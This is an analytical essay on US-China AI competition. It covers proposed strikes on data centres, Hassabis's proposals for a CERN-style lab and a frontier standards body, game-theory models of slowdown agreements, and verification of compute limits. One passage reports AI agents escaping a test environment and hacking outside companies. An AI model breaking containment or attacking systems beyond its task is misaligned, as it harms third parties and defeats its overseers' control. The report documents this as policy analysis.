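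Attacks on data centres became less hypothetical in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East during a conflict with the United States, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The strikes also interrupted the facilities' power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. In April, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Guard had threatened to hit the Stargate AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

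A few months earlier, Delaney had described physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects as far outside accepted behaviour. Iran's attack weakens that norm and confirms that fairly simple weapons can damage these buildings. It is weaker evidence about deterrence between superpowers, because Iran was already at war, hit sites outside the United States, and was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Delaney expects that China would also be more willing to consider such attacks if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

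### Whether a standoff would be better than a race

A person can think MAIM is likely and still want to avoid it. Delaney compares three outcomes: a standoff that ends in nuclear war, a standoff that leads to a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without Chinese interference. The choice among them depends on how bad the war would be, how much extra time would help with alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one the United States dominates.

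Suppose that a slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 80%, that a shared future would be as good as an American one, and that nuclear war would be a total loss. If racing carried no risk of war, the standoff would be the better choice as long as its risk of war was below 37.5%. If someone valued the shared future only 70% as much, the limit would fall to about 11%. These numbers are not Delaney's. Under these assumptions, two people could agree about the danger of AI but disagree about MAIM because of what they think of China.

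The disagreement matters now because the two views call for opposite preparations. A supporter of MAIM would keep data centres remote and their security below the highest level, make Beijing more aware of the dangers of a race, and have war plans ready. A supporter of an American race would bury or disperse the data centres, threaten severe retaliation for sabotage, and try to convince China that the United States had no plans to crush it. Both could support research on alignment and verification. A government that did some of each could easily end up with the worst combination. For example, it might protect its data centres so well that only missiles could stop them, while telling its rivals that it expected them to object.

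### CNAS and the argument over strikes

CNAS has brought this kind of planning closer to the U.S. government, and it treats the United States as the possible saboteur. Stokes assumes AGI will arrive and describes five ways it could change the balance of power: through economic growth, control of information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political upheaval. He follows American and Chinese choices through four phases, from both countries seeking AGI to both having it. He adds that governments may not be able to tell the phases apart, because AGI might arrive gradually or unseen.

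Stokes recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He wants it to develop technically sophisticated ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, which makes more sense than counting chips alone. If China develops AGI first, he wants Washington to be ready to copy or steal the technology. He also asks for diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

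Press coverage concentrated on bombing. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted the report's observation that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". It also quoted a passage in which Stokes describes how a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The headline made the proposal sound more favourable to strikes than it was, since an exercise on when to intervene could just as well lead officials to conclude that they should not.

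At an online event in September, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify strikes on Chinese data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, called it extremely reckless to strike them over how China might or might not use them in future, and warned of a hot war between two nuclear powers. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language article that drew on the South China Morning Post's coverage, reported Hartung's remarks and accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure.

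Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift as governments understand what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The reaction to CNAS suggests that norms have not shifted very far. It also illustrates a problem with signalling, because the Chinese-language article presented Stokes's proposed preparations for a contingency as a threat against China. The article acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that discussing such strikes in public poisons the atmosphere anyway.

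## What does Demis Hassabis propose, and how has it changed?

Demis Hassabis wants rivals to slow the AI race by agreement, whereas Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang would rely on the threat of sabotage. For years he favoured an international laboratory where scientists would work together on the last steps to AGI. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body to test the most capable models before release, a more modest plan that one government could start alone.

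He wrote that proposal as chief executive of Google DeepMind, three weeks before he became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still advises the people who now run the laboratory, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the restructuring followed model delays and several high-profile departures, so the wish to free him for policy work may not have been the only reason for it.

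### A CERN for the last steps to AGI

In a 2023 interview with the Guardian, Hassabis said he would love to see an equivalent of CERN for AI safety. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he reasoned that governments took too long to coordinate on climate change and that the world must not repeat that delay with AI. He also mentioned the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as possible models. Chatham House, the London research institute, discusses the same three institutions as templates for governing AI.

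The IPCC, the IAEA and CERN do very different jobs. The IPCC reviews existing research and summarizes it for governments. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. An AI version of either would leave today's developers in charge of building AGI. At CERN, many countries pay for one set of machines and their scientists run the experiments together, so an AI version could change who builds AGI.

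By 2026 Hassabis was using the comparison in that stronger sense. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that if he could have waved a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility "perhaps like a CERN". The best scientists would have criticised each other's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. He thought this might have delayed AGI by ten years, but society would not have had to wait for the benefits, because researchers could have turned parts of the work into specialised systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

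Hassabis said chatbots had changed that. He was surprised by how well AI could learn language from internet text alone, and the result was a commercial product that companies could improve with money and engineering.

Others have worked out the idea in more detail. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a small but growing coalition of companies and countries that would build highly secure chips and data centres and agree on how to scale AI safely beyond human level (Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*). CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution for trustworthy AI with its own research teams, plus programme directors who would fund outside work.

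An institution like CFG's could do useful research while companies kept racing, but the laboratory Hassabis imagined was meant to let scientists take their time, which they couldn't do if a competitor could reach AGI first. CERN never had this problem because no company expected large profits from the Higgs boson. A CERN for the last steps to AGI would therefore need the leading developers to join or stop, and Hassabis has never explained how to get them to do either.

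### Warnings about the race, and a conditional pause

Hassabis has long been pessimistic about cooperation. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Any rules had "to be international", he said, because otherwise nations would compete. He had no specific plan for achieving this, and thought the world's record on climate change was a bad sign.

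In June 2025, at a festival in London, Hassabis again called for international cooperation but said it looked "quite difficult" in the current geopolitical context. The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* noted that China was among the 58 signatories of the Paris summit's call for more coordination. The United States and Britain had refused to sign.

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, and described an international CERN for the final steps, with philosophers, social scientists and economists as well as engineers. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would achieve nothing unless every country accepted at least "some kind of minimum standards".

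New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who pointed out that this was easy to say, since nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. His point is fair, because a promise to stop if everyone else stops requires nothing until they do. But there is some evidence that Hassabis meant it. The same month, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported that shortages of components such as memory chips were limiting how quickly AI could scale. Hassabis responded, without attaching any condition, that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast".

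In his answer at Davos, Hassabis also proposed a worldwide pause and minimum standards. A pause would be much harder to achieve, because every serious developer would have to stop, while minimum standards would let them all continue if they met certain requirements. He called for minimum standards again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, and his later proposals build on them.

Hassabis's own forecasts also left little time to create an international laboratory. On a Davos panel with Amodei, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. At Stanford he expected it around 2030, give or take a year. The laboratory would take years to negotiate and build, so anyone who believed his forecasts had reason to look for something faster.

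### The July 2026 framework

On 14 July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA.

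The timing was partly due to events in Washington. In June, the Trump administration issued an export-control order that froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already briefed the administration, other laboratory leaders and European officials, and hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

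Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire excellent engineers and buy enough compute for large-scale tests. Hassabis told Axios that most board members should be independent, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He also wanted the body to adapt quickly. At Stanford he had complained that a rule written for the AI of two years ago would already be "ancient history".

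The body would use benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, to decide which models to examine. A model that reached certain scores would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". This could apply to any such model, open or closed, from any country. Models below the thresholds, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details, vet key staff, fund safety research and maintain strong cybersecurity. (Hendrycks, by contrast, wants security that a superpower could still get through.)

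At first, laboratories would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests, including tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Evaluators would also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and check that a model produced reasoning people could read. Laboratories would help design the early tests, which the body might update every quarter. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret so developers could not train their models to pass.

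Hassabis wrote that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", they could quickly be formalised, and passing them would then be required for deployment in the American market. He did not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough, or which law would give the body its power. The AI body would start without the kind of legal authority that FINRA has, which can discipline brokers because American law requires most of them to belong to it.

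"Up to 30 days" is also a maximum. A company could hand over a model a few days before launch and still comply, although evaluators might need weeks to find a subtle problem.

Hassabis wants the body to update its benchmarks as AI improves. If the qualifying scores rise with the best models, a model that needed testing in 2027 might be exempt in 2029 without having become any safer. He told Axios that within 18 months, today's cyber capabilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones could be in open-source models that no government controls. The body could keep dangerous older models from becoming exempt by fixing the thresholds for dangerous abilities and raising only the general ones, but the framework does not specify this.

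Most of the industry liked the plan. The Information reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised it, but doubted that the praise would achieve much. According to Axios, Amodei had already called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models. Hassabis and Amodei therefore both wanted Washington to regulate their companies, but Amodei would give the authority to a government agency.

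### How would a slowdown work?

Under the framework, the standards body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the situation became serious enough. This is the framework's most important power, but it is described in only part of one sentence. Semafor reported it as a potential "mandated pause", which is stronger than what Hassabis wrote. He did not say what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last, or whether a laboratory could refuse.

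The reason for having one is clearer. At Stanford, Hassabis described AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each participant gains by defecting whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. The following table shows one laboratory's payoffs for testing carefully and for rushing, using illustrative numbers that are not his.

| This laboratory's choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival rushes |
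|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 |
| Rush and lose access to the US market | 2 | −1 |

Without a regulator, rushing gives a laboratory a better result in both columns. Both laboratories rush and get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if both had been careful. If a laboratory that rushes loses the American market, which is worth 2 here, being careful gives a better result whatever the rival does. The best argument for making the tests compulsory is that neither company then has to trust the other.

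The rule has much less effect on a laboratory that sells little in the United States. A laboratory that made only a fifth of its sales there would lose 0.4 instead of 2, and would still gain by rushing. On these numbers, it would have to make more than half its sales in America before the rule changed its decision. Hassabis describes a "double race", between companies and between the United States and China. Control over the American market could greatly affect the race between companies, but it would have little effect on the race between states, because a government that wants AI for its armed forces is not looking for American customers.

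Testing models before release is also different from slowing their development. A company could use its strongest model internally for months before offering it to the public, or never release it at all. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside the laboratory during that time. Hassabis lists control of self-improving systems among the problems ahead, but only a coordinated slowdown would affect those systems before release. A secret government project would escape the tests, because they apply only to models sold or deployed in the American market. The framework would therefore not stop the kind of national programme that Schmidt and his co-authors fear most.

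### An American body for an international problem

Hassabis proposes starting with the United States because it has the economic and technical standing to take the first step. He hopes its work will become the basis for international standards, and that other countries will then agree on how to manage the most serious risks and give everyone access to the benefits.

Hassabis previously insisted that rules be international, and in January he said action by the West alone would be no use. He now proposes that the United States, one of the two main competitors, write the rules first. This is a large change, but part of it reflects the difference between a pause and a testing rule. A unilateral pause lets competitors catch up, while a unilateral testing rule mainly delays releases and also applies to foreign models in the American market.

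ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* noted that it was unclear why China would heed an American standards body. For a Chinese company, complying would mean giving an unreleased model to an organisation that answers to the US government and works with the National Laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Developers about to publish their model's weights anyway might not mind much, but those with secrets to protect surely would. Beijing could also forbid them to take part. Washington could use the tests to keep out foreign competitors, which would benefit Google.

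An American proposal can lead to an international institution. The IAEA grew out of a proposal by President Eisenhower in 1953, and the Soviet Union helped negotiate its statute and sat on its board from the start. Hassabis has not offered other governments a comparable role. His essay mentions independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and Axios also lists industry and government, but neither mentions seats for other countries. If China had to accept the rules before it could influence them, it would probably treat the body as part of American policy.

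Hassabis's proposal could also benefit his own company at home. He leads no competing laboratory today, but he is a senior figure at Google, which would be among the first Frontier Labs, help pay for the body and help design its early tests. In an August note to staff, which he and Pichai published, he wrote that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here" and that he believed it would. An independent board majority and secret tests would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it, since the body would still need their money and, at first, their voluntary cooperation.

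### Support for Amodei and the British government

In September, Hassabis backed Amodei's plan for pacing AI development. He said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO* (2026). That fits his own call for a possible slowdown, but the endorsement is too short to show that he shares Amodei's views on how democracies should use their lead.

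The British government then gave him a more international project to support. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on four points:

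- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham had spoken to Hassabis and Amodei two days earlier. Hassabis reposted the prime minister's statement on X early on 1 December, Beijing time. He called human oversight and adaptable safety and security standards essential and said he looked forward to working with governments, according to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), which still called him chief executive. IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) presented the post as a call for the world to manage AI risks together.

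Both reports describe a general endorsement without a commitment to particular terms. The G20 is nonetheless a better setting for what Hassabis wanted in 2025, because China is a member and could help negotiate the rules. Burnham has also asked Britain's AI Security Institute to work with companies on new international standards. These could complement or compete with the standards of an American testing body, and Hassabis has not said which should prevail if they differ.

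### Google's weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, a week before he warned in Paris about the race, Hassabis put his name to a rather different message, announcing that Google had dropped its list of AI uses it would not pursue. The company had published the list in its 2018 AI principles, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The list included weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

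James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Hassabis announced the new principles the same day in *Responsible AI* (2025). Their post does not mention weapons or the end of the pledge. They describe a global competition for AI leadership and say they believe "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They also say that companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

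Google's *Responsible AI* replaces the old prohibitions with commitments to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. These commitments could permit military work that the company would previously have refused. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) confirms that the revised principles still guide the company.

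The post does not contradict what Hassabis said in Paris, since one can want democracies to lead and also want every country to accept common safety rules. The change to the principles is harder to reconcile with his warnings about a race to the bottom, in which competition makes companies abandon precautions they would otherwise keep. Google gave up a restriction on itself and cited global competition as part of the background. Hassabis may have thought that refusing all weapons work was a poor precaution, or he may have accepted a corporate decision he could not prevent, but the post contains no evidence of either.

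### Does he reject dominance, or only the race?

Hassabis has consistently criticised the AI race, including while running one of the companies in it, and says that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" matters more to him than commercial competition (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). Ahmed also reports that Hassabis enjoys a commercial battle and responded to the launch of ChatGPT with "This is war". Together, these attitudes suggest that he is unlikely to slow down unless his competitors do.

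His remarks on dominance are less direct. At Stanford he said it would obviously be wrong for only a few people, a few companies "or even a few nations" to benefit from AGI. A dominant state could meet that standard by sharing medicines and cheap energy with the whole world, and still decide what everyone else was allowed to do. Amodei's entente combines an offer to share benefits with military superiority.

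The CERN proposal comes closest to rejecting dominance. If scientists from all the major powers built AGI together, no government would have sole control of it, provided the members shared the results and nobody ran a secret project. Hassabis has not made that argument himself. He argues that the project would allow more careful science and involve more of society. In these statements he does not discuss nuclear deterrents, military superiority or how a rival should respond to a bid for monopoly.

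Hassabis opposes the race and wants the benefits of AGI to reach everyone, but he has not said that no state should hold a decisive advantage. He has endorsed democratic leadership, and his framework would let the United States keep any lead it had as long as its models passed the tests. A coordinated slowdown that applied only to American laboratories could reduce that lead, so he would need China to take part.

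## Could the United States and China keep an agreement to restrain AI?

A slowdown that included China would need an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Both governments would probably be safer if it held, but each could gain by breaking it and would suspect the other of doing so. So far they have agreed in writing to discuss AI and to contact each other about incidents, but not to limit anything they build.

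### Why each side would be tempted to cheat

This is the prisoner's dilemma that Hassabis sees between AI companies, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also applies it to countries. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative.

| | China restrains its AI | China races |
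|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains its AI** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **The United States races** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

As with the companies, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, and signing a treaty doesn't change these payoffs. So both race, and each gets 2 instead of the 6 it would get if both held back.

Repeated dealing can change the result, because a government that cheats this year may lose the other's cooperation in later years. Suppose each side keeps the agreement until it catches the other cheating, and then races for good. A cheater gains 4 a year until the other side finds out, and loses 4 a year afterwards. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation in any given year. Let *d* be how much a government values next year compared with this one, allowing for the chance that there will be no agreement left to benefit from. Keeping the agreement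 pays if

*p* ≥ (1 − *d*) / *d*

If *d* is 0.9, inspectors need only an 11% chance of catching a cheat each year. Even quite poor verification can therefore work, provided both governments expect to deal with each other for a long time.

The contest over AI may not last long. If there is also a one-in-three chance each year that it ends for good, for instance because one side gains a decisive advantage, *d* falls to 0.6 and inspectors need a 67% chance of catching a violation. If *d* is below 0.5, even perfect inspectors would not be enough. The formula also leaves out the gain from winning outright, which would make cheating more attractive.

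Inspectors can also accuse a country that is complying. If the chance of this were 5% each year, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false accusation in ten years. Under the strict rule above, one false accusation would end an agreement both sides were keeping. The two countries would need a way to discuss a suspicion before acting on it.

All of this assumes that a government would like to race alone if it could, but one that feared losing control of its own AI might not. Suppose it rates loss of control at −10, as bad as winning alone would be good. A 20% chance of losing control then lowers the value of racing alone to 6, the same as mutual restraint. At any higher risk, the government would rather hold back as long as it expected its rival to do the same. The main task would then be to reassure each government that the other was holding back, which is easier than policing a rival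 that wants to cheat. The prospects for an agreement therefore depend heavily on how dangerous the two governments think the technology is, and they may not agree.

### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true, such as a country's claim that it has kept to an agreement. For AI, inspectors would have to find out who has the chips, what is in the data centres, whether anyone is training a forbidden model, and how much of the research is being done by AI alone.

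Specialists differ on how close governments are to being able to verify such an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verifying many kinds of agreement is likely feasible, even if governments need it very soon, given substantial political will and some participation from the countries under inspection. Leicht and Singer are more cautious in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment discussion. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Both assessments can be right, since the 2025 paper considers what governments could build if they tried, while Singer describes what they have now.

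The chips are the easiest place to start. A register could track each one from the factory to the data centre, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this among the measures that governments need to begin early. Chips already sold are harder to find, and some have been smuggled. The register would also need to cover Chinese factories. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few of the NVIDIA chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As China relies less on American chips, Washington will be less able to track the chips China uses without Beijing's help.

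Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are used for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require operators to declare their workloads, and would let an international technical body restrict how the chips run. One restriction would limit the speed of the connections between chips, which is meant to prevent large-scale training while still allowing inference (running a finished model).

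Limiting the speed of links between groups of chips might hold back training while leaving chatbots usable. During training, the groups work on different data and must keep combining their results. In a rough calculation for a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange might involve two terabytes. A fast data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second can carry that in 40 seconds, so 100,000 exchanges take about 46 days. Over a link of one gigabit a second, they would take about 50 years. Answering a customer's question needs very little traffic between groups, so the slower link would hardly affect a chatbot.

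Developers could get around the limit by exchanging results less often. If each group worked alone for 500 steps at a time, training would need only 200 exchanges over the slow link, which would take 37 days. Researchers have already trained smaller models roughly this way. Inference and training are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task a huge number of times and the developer trains it on the results, so much of the computing is inference.

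Other proposals would build verification into the equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions chips that can only run existing models, secure hardware that could enforce agreed rules on a chip's use, and data centres that both sides trust. All of these would take years to engineer, and each country would have to believe the other had not put a back door in them.

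AI-run research is the hardest to check, because it happens inside a laboratory and may look like ordinary work. Leicht considers "embedded evaluators" the most obvious mechanism. These are independent people with access to a company's internal models, logs and communications, as Amodei suggested in his September essay. But companies would first have to agree on what to limit, such as their models' abilities, their use of compute, or the share of their resources spent on developing new systems. An American company might accept an American evaluator but would be much less willing to let someone from China read its messages, and a Chinese company would be just as reluctant to admit an American. An AI inspector that reports only yes or no, as in the MAIM proposal, would reduce this problem if both sides trusted it.

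### Progress that needs little compute

Nearly all these methods work only if dangerous AI development requires a great many chips. That assumption is weak if Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is right that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities.

Suppose a treaty banned any training run that used more than a tenth of the compute needed for today's best model. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, then after just over two years developers could legally train a model as capable as today's best. They might not need a large building. A run a tenth the size of the earlier 32,000-chip example would take about 3,200 chips for the same 90 days. A year later, at the same rate of improvement, the same result would take about 1,100 chips, which would fit in a few dozen racks. Inspectors would have a much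 harder time finding those than a data centre with its own power station.

Besides lowering the limit every year, governments could try to restrict research into better methods. That would mean monitoring what scientists work on and discuss, since people can carry important ideas out of a laboratory in their heads. Interviews and whistleblower protections would help, especially where people can safely report their government. A country could also avoid training a model by stealing a finished one, which is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists the protection of model weights.

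Small secret projects are the biggest weakness of an agreement based on compute. Inspectors are least likely to find them, and a government that risked running one might well hope to win outright, in which case the threat of losing future cooperation would do little to deter it. Checks on compute would still help slow the large commercial projects where most of the known progress is happening. A country that made a breakthrough on a small scale would also need many more chips to use it widely, which might give others some warning.

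### What governments have agreed, in writing and otherwise

In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

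China then presented itself as the champion of cooperation. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI organisation open to all countries. Xi Jinping opened the following year's conference, where China and 28 other countries created a new body, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*. Asia Times describes the other 28 as mainly from the Global South. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, China aims to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI.

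An organisation like this could spread common standards, but it could not inspect American laboratories unless the United States joined. The United States would object to a body founded by China for much the same reason that China would object to Hassabis's American one.

The two governments also agreed to hold an official AI dialogue when their presidents met in San Francisco in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva the following May, according to researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Geneva meeting stalled. The two sides discussed AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By then, White House officials acknowledged that systems like Anthropic's Mythos had made a channel to China essential for avoiding conflicts, Republic World reported in *Trump–Xi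 Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*.

The Beijing summit produced no written AI commitment that both sides announced. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no explicit mention of technology issues in either side's account of the meeting. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that Trump and Bessent had confirmed it only informally.

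The September summit in Washington produced more in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published the same two items but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

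| Meeting | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | No explicit mention of AI in either side's account of the meeting | An agreement to start an official dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | No definition of an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | In China's account, a call by Xi for more coordination on AI safety and for human control | "Joint guardrails" (Trump); human involvement in major military actions (Bessent) |

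An incident in July shows how the channel could be used. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. One of them, Hugging Face, detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing, according to Fortune (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing could easily have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick call might have prevented a crisis. But for several days nobody in Washington could have explained what had happened, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

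In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention weapons. Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

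Bessent described the military understanding on television the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how this would work. Thorbecke calls it "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. The understanding would not slow the development of AI, and it would be very hard to verify, since an inspector looking at a drone could not tell whether its software would wait for a person's approval in a war.

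Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent saw no conflict between competing and keeping humans involved in military decisions. He is right about that narrow promise, but an agreement on chips or training runs would have to cover what the two countries are competing over.

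### Would a slowdown be a gift to China?

President Trump answered the calls for a slowdown in September with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reports that he has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. In Shenzhen he added that regulation could hamper innovation, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented as a rejection of global rules.

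Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan for pacing would hurt the United States in both. Inspections, tests before release and withdrawal by the owner don't suit models that anyone can download and change. Leavy writes that China already leads in open-weight models. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months.

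Leavy's objection is a strong one against the United States slowing down alone, and most supporters of a slowdown would agree with it. The AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition want an international framework for this reason. But in Leicht's outline, American companies would first agree on a standard, the government would then make it law, and it would become international only "eventually". Unless China joined quickly, American companies would slow down first, and Leavy's objection would apply until China joined.

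A critic could also object that, even if China signed an agreement, equal rules would restrain the United States more. Journalists, courts and departing employees make it hard for an American company to keep a large violation secret, whereas the Chinese government has far more control over what its companies disclose. This imbalance is a good reason to insist on physical inspections and refuse a deal that depends on declarations, but a poor reason to refuse to negotiate.

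An agreement to slow AI development should be easier for the United States to accept than an agreement to halt it, because a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both countries agree to stop at the level of today's best American model, China catches up in six months. If both agree to advance at half speed, the United States stays just as far ahead in capability, and China needs a year to cover the same distance. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* described a proposal for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A slowdown would be harder to verify than a halt, because inspectors would have to measure how fast laboratories were improving and not only whether they had passed a set level. China might also refuse an agreement that made its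 second place permanent.

### What China says about restraint

China's Foreign Ministry first responded to the American calls for pacing by dismissing Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this reaction partly to a fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy. He thinks Beijing's position could change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

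There are some signs that the United States and China could keep an agreement to restrain AI. Thorbecke reports that a Chinese policy framework published in September lists loss of control among AI's risks, and that officials plan legislation covering AI's whole life cycle. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, said that no single company, industry or country could handle AI safety alone. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, said that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe.

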